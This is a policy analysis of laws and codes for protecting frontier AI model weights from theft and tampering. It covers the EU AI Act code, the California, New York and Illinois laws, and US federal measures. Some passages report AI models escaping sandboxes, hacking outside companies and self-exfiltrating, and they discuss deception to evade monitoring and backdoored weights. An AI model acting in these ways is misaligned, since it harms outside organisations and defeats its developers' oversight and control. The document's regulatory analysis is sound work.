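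AI models have also become possible attackers. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts model files, Axios reports. RAND's five classes of attacker describe people and institutions, and don't clearly cover a model acting without instructions. A model working inside its developer's network already has some of an insider's access, and may have permission to change code. People can also use such models to attack. If amateurs can rent a model with the skills of a criminal syndicate, level 1 defences will no longer stop them.

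## The EU code of practice for the most capable models

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" in the EU to protect those models from theft. Models have systemic risk if they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply.

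### Article 55 and the code

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties in Article 55: evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, which is about as vague as the "appropriate" level it requires of high-risk systems, but lawmakers did not postpone this duty.

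The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that deals with Article 55. The experts who led the drafting said in an accompanying statement that they had assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. In the hospital example, the code could apply to the model company. It covers models rather than the systems built on them, so it would not have required Microsoft to prevent EchoLeak.

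CSET says signing the code gives companies a "presumption of conformity", although the Act formally gives that only to companies that follow a harmonised standard. Until such a standard exists, signatories can rely on the code, and other providers have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had already said it would not sign, but Article 55 still applies to it.

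### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

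On 24 August, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and then risks a fine.

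*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

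Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the models involved were being tested. The code clearly covers development as well as sale. Under the Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model's lifecycle also begins when its main training run starts. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If the exemption covers models that a company has trained but not released, a signatory could leave such a model poorly protected without risking a fine. This would be a serious gap because a model is worth stealing as soon as its training ends.

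### Naming the attackers

Commitment 6 of the code covers security. The provider first sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The provider must also consider its models' current and expected capabilities.

The code's glossary sets a minimum for the company's security goal. It describes the outsiders as roughly equal to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They start with major infrastructure for cyber attacks but no access to the company. RAND's level 3 should stop attackers of about this kind. The insiders include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have joined the staff. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders, so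 the company's goal under the code should be broader than ASL-3.

The minimum does not include intelligence agencies. Each company decides for itself whether it expects them to attack, and must add them if it does. It is hard to see how the developer of a model that could help build weapons could honestly leave them out.

The provider then applies the security measures in Appendix 4, and may introduce them in stages as its models become more capable. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, the appendix recommends keeping encryption keys on a particular kind of security chip, but a company that already stores its keys safely on other hardware could keep using that hardware.

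Finally, the provider reports all this to the AI Office. The report has to explain how the measures meet the goal, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's, and justify every replacement. It is normally due by the time the model goes on sale, but a company acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report first. The interim report need not describe the security measures, so the AI Office might not learn how a company protects a new model until three weeks after customers start using it.

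The public learns much less, because companies have to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details. CSET criticises the code for leaving outsiders little to examine.

### The measures in Appendix 4

The appendix has five groups of measures. The table gives one example from each.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login to the company's network |
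| Weights in storage, transport and use | A secure register of every device and location that holds a copy |
| Interfaces to the weights | A check at least every six months on which people and programs have access |
| Insiders | Background checks on people who might be able to read or change the weights |
| Assurance | Frequent red-teaming to test network and physical access |

Most of these are similar to measures in RAND's report, but the code gives fewer numbers. For instance, it tells companies to limit how many people have direct access to the weights but, unlike RAND, suggests no figure. It also recommends limiting how fast data can leave through an interface, but lets the company choose the rate.

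A more serious weakness in the assurance group is that regular outside security reviews are meant for companies whose "internal expertise is inadequate", but each company judges its own expertise. A company that overrates its security team is therefore the least likely to order a review, even though it needs one most.

### A model as an insider threat

The code's definition of insider threats covers AI models as well as people. It includes "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's storage. RAND's classes of attacker did not clearly cover such a model. Treating it as an insider makes sense, because defences at the edge of the network do little against an attacker that starts inside.

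The main measure against self-exfiltration is a sandbox, a closed environment such as a virtual machine that restricts what the model's programs can reach. Under the code, companies must also check training data for signs of tampering, because a model might sabotage the training of another model. The experiments on poisoned data showed that such checks can miss a great deal.

Sandboxes can also fail. Constantin reports that the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face had first escaped from its test environment. The model attacked another company rather than stealing weights, but an agent that can leave its sandbox has already defeated the main protection against self-exfiltration. Developers therefore need the other measures too. For example, an alarm that sounds when someone copies weights to an unapproved device works equally well whether an employee or a model does the copying.

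If a model copies itself out of the company's systems, the company has five days from learning of the model's involvement to send the AI Office a first report. That seems slow, since the Cyber Resilience Act requires early warnings within 24 hours and stolen weights can spread around the world in even less time.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the code divides duties within a single organisation, whereas ETSI's standard and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems divide them between organisations. The commitment covers all systemic risks, including those from poor security, and describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be good enough.

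| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Oversee how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body |
| Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them |
| Support and monitor that work | Another executive, such as a chief risk officer |
| Give the board assurance that it works | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

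The executive who monitors risk must not also run the business activities that create it. For example, a research team may want to copy a model's weights to a less secure group of computers to meet a launch date. The head of research is responsible for the risk but also wants the launch to succeed, and can easily persuade themselves that the copy will be safe for a week. A chief risk officer has no stake in the launch and can object or take the matter to the board. The auditor later checks whether both did their jobs. Banks have long separated these roles for the same reason.

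Taking all responsibility for risk away from the head of research could weaken security, because that person decides every day where the weights go and would have less reason to be careful if security were entirely someone else's job.

The separation has limits. The code does not give the chief risk officer a veto, and in most companies both executives report to a chief executive who also wants the launch. A company may also choose a different arrangement if it can show that responsibilities are clear. In a small company, one board member can handle oversight and one executive can handle monitoring, and the code does not clearly repeat the separation rule for that executive. The code also never mentions a head of information security, who would probably carry out much of Commitment 6.

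The board must ensure that the people with these tasks have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Employees who report a risk to the authorities should not suffer for it. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which an employee could use to report, for example, that the chief executive had overruled the risk officer.

### Models weaker than an open one

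A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A good argument for this exemption is that a thief who can download a better model for free has little reason to steal a worse one, and expensive protection for the worse model would do little to reduce the danger to society.

The code does not say which capabilities count in the comparison. This matters because a model can be worse at most tasks but better at a dangerous one, such as finding flaws in software. Elsewhere, if a company wants lighter duties because its model is as safe as an older one, the code requires it to compare the two on both general and risk-specific tests. The Commission should require the same comparison here.

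The exemption removes the measures against insiders who tamper with a model or its training data, as well as the protection against theft. A better model on the internet does not reduce the danger of tampering. If thousands of hospitals used assistants built on an older model, an intruder who planted a backdoor in its weights could harm patients in all of them. Article 55 itself contains no such exemption. A sensible rule would relax the protection of secrecy for weaker models but keep the protection against tampering.

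The code also does not specify who must have made the better model available. Read literally, the exemption applies even if someone posted that model's weights online without permission, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. One company's failure to protect its model could therefore exempt every company with a weaker model from Commitment 6.

### When the weights are published or deleted

The security duty for a model ends when its weights become publicly available for download or when the company securely deletes them. Most of the measures, such as encryption and guards, would be pointless once anyone may copy the weights. Requiring secrecy forever would effectively ban open-weight models, which researchers can study closely and hospitals can run in their own buildings. Deletion is also a reasonable end point, although the code doesn't define "securely" or require proof. The register of copies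 should at least help a company find everything it has to erase.

A company cannot avoid the cost of protecting a dangerous model by publishing it. Under other parts of the code, it may release a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, and its safeguards must be robust enough for the planned method of release. Models with open weights will find it hard to meet this test, because anyone who has the weights can remove most safeguards. The weakness, again, is that the company decides which risks are acceptable.

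The end of the duty causes more problems for people who use the model afterwards. They may download a copy that an attacker has altered, and the publisher cannot recall a flawed original. The publisher must still monitor the model while offering it and report serious incidents to the authorities, but Commitment 6 no longer requires it to protect users' security.

Signing the files and announcing serious flaws would take the publisher little effort and does not depend on keeping the weights secret, so there is no good reason for the duty to end completely. Like ETSI's standard, the code does not cover the websites that host model files.

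Most of the work therefore falls to whoever builds a product on the model. In the hospital's case, that is the software firm, which chooses the copy and can check it. The hospital is unlikely to discover that the firm used an altered model. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the AI Office has a complaint channel for companies that build on others' models, and that it covers cybersecurity. A firm could use it if a supplier failed to protect a model that the supplier keeps private, but would have much less to complain about if the model were published.

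### Should companies choose their own goal?

Letting companies set a goal above the code's minimum has advantages. A model that barely passes the training threshold does not need the protection that RAND recommends against leading states, and a single high standard would be a heavy burden if hundreds of models came under the code. Companies also know their own systems and can adopt a better defence without waiting for someone to revise a list.

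But the company that chooses the goal also pays to meet it, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. CSET similarly points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk in general is acceptable. They must define their limits in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a launch, but a limit that was too generous from the start would still comply with the code.

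METR's example framework, written for an imaginary developer, shows how a company could tie its security goal to what its model can do. Under one threshold, the developer would have to reach RAND's security level 3 before building a model that succeeds half the time at hacking tasks that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR adds that the code does not prescribe these thresholds and that the measures might not be sufficient. Another company could choose a higher threshold for the same security level, or not refer to RAND at all.

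The AI Office can challenge a weak goal, but to do so it needs staff who understand both the model and its defences. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026. The experts who drafted the code had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. A small office can more easily check whether a company has met a fixed minimum than argue with each company about which attackers to expect.

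The present minimum is also likely to become outdated. It defines attackers by their number, skill and budget, but AI models that are good at hacking could let a much smaller group do the work of ten professionals. The best solution would be a minimum that rises with a model's capabilities. The Commission would specify which attackers a developer must withstand at each level, including states at the highest, and the developer would choose how to meet that requirement. The drafters recommended reviewing the code about every two years, so the Commission could make this change in 2027 without amending the AI Act.

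## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: what developers must do and disclose about securing weights

Three American states also let AI companies decide how well to protect their model weights, but require the largest companies to publish a plan and follow it. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect a year later. Under all three laws, a company usually does not have to report the theft of its weights until the theft has led to serious harm.

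### One template, three states

The laws are similar because New York and Illinois largely copied California. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign only with major changes. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul proposed replacing the bill with text nearly identical to California's SB 53, and that legislators won back a few stronger provisions. The rewritten version became law in March 2026. Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same template.

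The table compares the texts of the three laws, taken from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; plan and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who must publish a plan | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same | Same |
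| What the plan covers | How the company "approaches" securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer | How it "handles" this, "in detail" | Same as California |
| When stolen weights are reportable | If death or bodily injury results | Same | Same |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
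| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

In all three states, a company must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

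The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the one in the EU AI Act. In the hospital example, only the model company could reach it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model. Fine-tuning a licensed model on clinical notes should not bring the software firm under the law either, because the definition is based on the computing power the developer itself used.

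The revenue test also leaves a gap, because a developer with little revenue could have a model worth stealing. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very capable model before it earned much. It would have to report serious incidents, but would not have to publish a plan for protecting its weights. The main penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up could fail to report an incident without risking those penalties.

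None of the laws defines "unreleased". It probably means weights the company has not given out, but it could mean the weights of models not yet on sale, which would leave out every model customers already use. The laws have a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others, so lawmakers could have written "undeployed" if they had meant the second reading. Since the weights of a model on sale are still worth stealing, a careful company would cover both.

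### A plan to follow or a level to reach

SB 53 and its two successors require large developers to disclose their security measures but do not require those measures to be adequate. A large developer must publish a plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework. It must also "implement" and "comply with" that plan, and can be penalized if it doesn't.

A developer that promises two people will approve every copy of its weights breaks the law if it then lets a researcher make a copy alone. Another developer that promises only "commercially sensible precautions" may well comply while letting dozens of researchers keep copies on their laptops, even though its security is far worse. The rule can therefore penalize the company with the better plan, and a cautious lawyer would advise promising as little as possible.

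An analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Still, a company's plan must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, so it might have to explain leaving out NIST's guidance or RAND's five security levels. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith.

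New York could go further without passing another law. Its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, a power that California's Office of Emergency Services mostly lacks. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. It could use that experience to specify what a description "in detail" must contain, starting with the kinds of attacker the company expects to stop.

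A developer can also lower its own standard. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In May 2025, before SB 53, Anthropic decided to stop counting sophisticated insiders among the attackers it had to withstand. A similar change to a framework would still be legal today, but the developer would have to publish its reasons.

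#### The Illinois audit

Illinois differs from the other two states in requiring a yearly audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result. The report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the framework.

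In the example of the two developers, an auditor would probably catch the first one's missing approval. The second one's laptops would be harder to criticise, because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its plan, not whether the plan is good. The audit is still valuable, since without it the state would have to rely mostly on the company's own account. A bill introduced in May 2026 would also add third-party verification in New York. Smith Moses (2026), a website that tracks legislation, listed the bill as still in committee.

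From January 2028, the Illinois law requires developers to have and follow a framework that describes their safeguards. Some descriptions make the law sound stronger than this. Nee, for example, writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that from January 2027 it requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft and tampering.

#### What SB 1047 would have required

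California nearly enacted the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, which would have required developers to put "reasonable" cybersecurity protections in place before they began to train a covered model. The protections would have had to suit the risks, including attacks by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as state hacking groups. The duty would have covered all copies under the developer's control, so its scope would not have depended on the meaning of "unreleased".

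The bill's standard, "reasonable", is about as vague as "appropriate" in the EU AI Act, and the bill did not set a numbered security level like RAND's. But a company could not have complied merely by promising little, because a court judging its care could have asked whether its safety plan was worse than those of companies with similar models. The bill also required the plan to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it.

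*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, written before SB 1047 reached the governor, called the bill's language on advanced persistent threats its biggest flaw. It also predicted that the bill would make American companies less productive and help their Chinese rivals. The worry about state attackers has some basis, since the experts RAND interviewed could not agree on whether anyone can seriously hinder a leading state. But SB 1047 called for reasonable protections against such attackers, and a company could have met that duty and still had its weights stolen.

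Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections apply equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later.

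SB 1047 and SB 53 set very different requirements for developers, and not only on weights. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. An early draft of SB 53 instead required them to disclose whether they could do so, which a California State Assembly committee described as "a disclosure requirement only." The final version of SB 53 does not include that disclosure requirement.

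The first version of New York's RAISE Act required a developer's plan to describe "reasonable" protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access, including by sophisticated actors, according to the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). A court could therefore have found the plan itself inadequate. The rewritten Act removed the reasonableness requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

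The maximum penalty under SB 53, $1 million, is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company large enough to need a framework. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. A developer that considered only the penalties would find it cheaper to break SB 53 than to build the isolated research network it promised in its framework.

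### An insider copies the weights

Suppose that in February 2027 an engineer at a large developer copies a new model's weights onto a private drive. The model could help someone build a biological weapon. The company learns of the copying a week later but cannot find the drive. It has no sign that anyone has used the copy or been hurt.

| Law | Must the company report the theft now? | To whom, and when |
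|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No report due |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No | No report due |
| Illinois | No | No report due |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Yes, if there is demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, within 72 hours |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if the theft demonstrably increases that risk | Attorney General, within 72 hours |

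The three laws in the top rows require reports of "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour rule only speeds up reports of critical safety incidents, so it does not yet cover the missing drive, however dangerous the model.

Theft can also become reportable if it leads to a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Losing the weights does not itself qualify, even if they are worth more than $1 billion, because the definition concerns harm from what a model does, such as carrying out a cyber attack without human supervision.

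The result would be different if the model had copied the file itself. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can trigger a report before anyone is hurt, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reporting that early makes sense, but waiting for an injury before reporting an employee who takes the same file makes much less sense.

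Now suppose that the engineer sells the drive, and in May a buyer uses the model in an attack that kills a patient. Because the theft has now resulted in death, the company would have 15 days from discovering this to tell California. New York and Illinois would allow 72 hours from when the company had enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also contrasts this deadline with California's. But the company would have no logs of how the stolen model was used, so it may never connect the death with its missing drive. By the time of the death, the authorities would also have lost three months in which they might have found the drive.

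The whistleblower section of California's law has a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident. Under it, the theft of weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees get the law's special protection, which covers those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. A security engineer who guards the weights should be among them. The wider definition does not expand the company's duty to report.

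That engineer could report to the Attorney General if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken its own framework, or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Illinois has similar protection, but defines catastrophic risk only in terms of death and injury. The amended New York act has no whistleblower section. In California and Illinois, an employee's report may therefore be the state's best chance of learning about a theft early.

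The company might call the FBI anyway, and a listed company may have to tell its investors about a serious breach. But a company that feared for its reputation would have a reason not to tell the states, and these laws would not require it to.

Some threshold seems justified, because if every unauthorised look at a file were reportable, officials would receive a stream of notices about employees with outdated permissions. SB 1047's test of increased risk would filter these out, but a company could spend much of the 72 hours it has to report debating whether the risk had "demonstrably" increased. A simpler rule would require companies to report any copy of a frontier model's weights that has left their control. Fear of publicity is a weak objection, since all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

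### What companies reveal, and what they may black out

SB 53 notes that the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. The frameworks' security commitments range from a named security level at Google DeepMind to Meta's promise to do what is commercially practicable. California's requirement that a company describe how it "approaches" security allows both kinds of commitment.

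There is no official evidence yet of how the law is working. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary of critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027. The Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports is due from the same date. Both will contain only anonymous, combined information. A count of zero incidents would be poor evidence that nobody had stolen any weights, because a theft like the engineer's would not appear in the incident figures.

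Publishing plans is meant to make companies behave better by letting customers, journalists and rivals hold them to their promises. California's legislators expected transparency to improve accountability, competition and public trust. Employees can also compare a published plan with what the company does, which matters because oversight depends heavily on whistleblowers.

The argument against disclosure is that thieves can read the plan too. A plan that named the equipment holding the encryption keys, or the buildings where researchers can reach the weights, would save an attacker weeks of work. Even a general statement can help an attacker. If a company says it does not plan for attacks by sophisticated insiders, a spy agency may decide to recruit an employee. But a capable agency would probably consider that anyway, while customers and lawmakers might not know about the gap unless the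 company had to disclose it.

Each law allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. This is a reasonable compromise for the public version, because a developer can redact details of its equipment and locations and still name the attackers it expects to stop.

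The three current laws give officials no right to obtain a developer's full, unredacted framework on request, so they would probably have to demand it in an investigation or lawsuit. However, an official who has read only a heavily redacted version may not know there is anything to investigate. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the full plan on request. The first version of New York's law would have done nearly the same, allowing redactions only where federal law required them.

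In Illinois, the auditor gets to see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may forbid the auditor to take notes or copies and may require the review to take place at its offices. These limits can be justified because attackers would want to steal security plans stored on an auditor's laptop. But the developer can redact the audit report before the state receives it. The law is slightly confused here, since it exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public release but doesn't require developers to hand them over. Illinois should let a few cleared officials read the full report at the developer's offices, under the same rules as the auditor.

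### Federal attempts to override the state laws

President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The administration later published a policy framework calling for federal law to override state AI laws, including those that regulate "AI development". In April 2026, the firm thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

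An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration has to persuade a court that the state exceeded its authority, or persuade Congress to override the law. Neither the courts nor Congress had removed these three laws by early December 2026. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that month that none of the three major federal proposals on frontier AI would override stronger state laws.

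The three states' rules on securing weights are similar enough that the usual argument for overriding state laws, that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules, is not very convincing so far. The laws use nearly the same words, and a developer that wrote one framework with the detail New York requires could probably use it in all three states. The different deadlines are inconvenient, but a company that always reported to each state's office within 72 hours would meet them all. Only the Illinois audit adds much work. The argument would become stronger if other states set their own technical requirements.

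California and New York may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois must designate any federal rules that qualify, but it also requires a comparable independent audit. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the federal government could limit some disclosures by contract without changing any law.

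A federal law that replaced these duties with stronger ones could improve security, particularly if it required companies to report a theft even when no one had yet been hurt. If a federal law only cancelled the state laws, large developers could withdraw their published security plans, or leave them online and stop following them.

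## What the US government might do to protect AI companies

The state laws leave each company to decide how well it protects its model weights. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of the leading AI companies is a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. It calls on the president to act, who can direct the intelligence agencies without waiting for Congress.

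### What a company cannot do for itself

An AI company can limit who copies its weights, but it cannot legally break into a foreign agency's computers to find out what that agency is planning.

| Task | What a company can do | What the federal government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Discover a planned attack | Study its own logs; buy threat reports | Intercept the attackers' communications |
| Check staff | Verify work history and criminal records | Compare names with intelligence files |
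| Test defences | Hire outside testers | Imitate state attackers, using secret methods |
| Respond to an attacker abroad | Close accounts; sue | Impose sanctions; prosecute; apply diplomatic pressure |

In December 2026 the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies' models, research and people (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that the Chinese Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. A state may also prefer tampering with a model to copying it. The think tank IAPS (2025) listed data poisoning and hidden backdoors alongside theft when it urged the government to use its "unique capabilities and authorities".

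Companies are trying to hire people with some of this expertise. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Former officers know how spies work, but they normally lose access to current secret reports when they leave, so companies still need someone in government to warn them about current threats.

The other argument for state help is that a company bears only part of the loss if a foreign state steals its model. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a Cipher Brief opinion article written after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, cites estimates that Chinese AI was only seven to ten months behind. Those estimates may be out of date, but the argument does not depend on the exact number. If the lead is short, the theft of one unreleased model could remove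 it, which would affect people beyond the company's shareholders.

Public evidence of the threat is less precise than the warnings. According to The Washington Times (2026), the security company CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies. The figure does not measure how many attacks succeeded or how many sought model weights, and CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells protection.

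AI companies can fix some known weaknesses without help from intelligence agencies. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how the security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026, reached internal code and proposed a harmless change as proof. Access to code is not access to model weights, but a state has far more resources than a startup. A company that has not stopped attackers with a startup's resources should do so at its own expense before it asks the NSA for help.

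Harjas concludes that America should not let its companies build more advanced AI until they can withstand state hackers. But RAND's experts disagreed on whether that is possible, so this condition might never be met. Harjas more convincingly criticises companies that justify racing by the need to stay ahead of China, since a lead that China can steal is not worth much.

### The June order and the September accord

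On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The order also directs agencies to strengthen federal systems and work with the private sector on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

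The order's specific tasks have less to do with protecting models. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, lists a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and patching software flaws. Both are useful, and AI companies can install the patches like anyone else, but neither requires developers to protect their model weights. The order also expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

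Leading companies made further voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

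The dates are awkward because the companies have to hire auditors a month before anyone knows the minimum standards. A safety team may also focus on what a model does for its users and leave protecting the weights to someone else. The January standards should therefore explicitly cover theft and tampering, and state which attackers a company has to stop. If they only require "appropriate" controls, the auditors will face the same problem as European auditors.

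Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work only with the government's help. The NSA says it is already working with AI companies to defend them, but its statement to Lotz did not describe what it provides.

### Export controls on models

The government has used one compulsory power, though not mainly to prevent theft. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mills reports that the department acted after someone found a way around the models' safeguards, which could give users dangerous hacking abilities.

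Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. On 26 June the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

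Mills calls this the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights. An earlier rule, from January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. The June letter also affected many people who never received any weights. When a customer sends a question to a hosted model, the weights stay on the company's servers and the customer receives only an answer, so it is doubtful whether this should count as exporting the model.

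A licence requirement offers limited protection against theft because spies will not apply for licences. It can still stop a company from sending weights to a poorly guarded data centre abroad, and it gives prosecutors another charge against an employee who takes them out of the country. The rule on foreign employees may keep out an occasional spy, but it also excludes every honest researcher of a restricted nationality. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, had received access in the ordinary way, and close monitoring of access would have been a more relevant safeguard than a nationality test.

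Export controls are even less useful for published weights, though Khawam thinks they can still work at the right chokepoints. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) counts 18 days when the two Anthropic models were unavailable and wants the government to have milder options. One such option for security would be an order to move weights to a better-protected network while customers keep using the model.

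### What Congress might add

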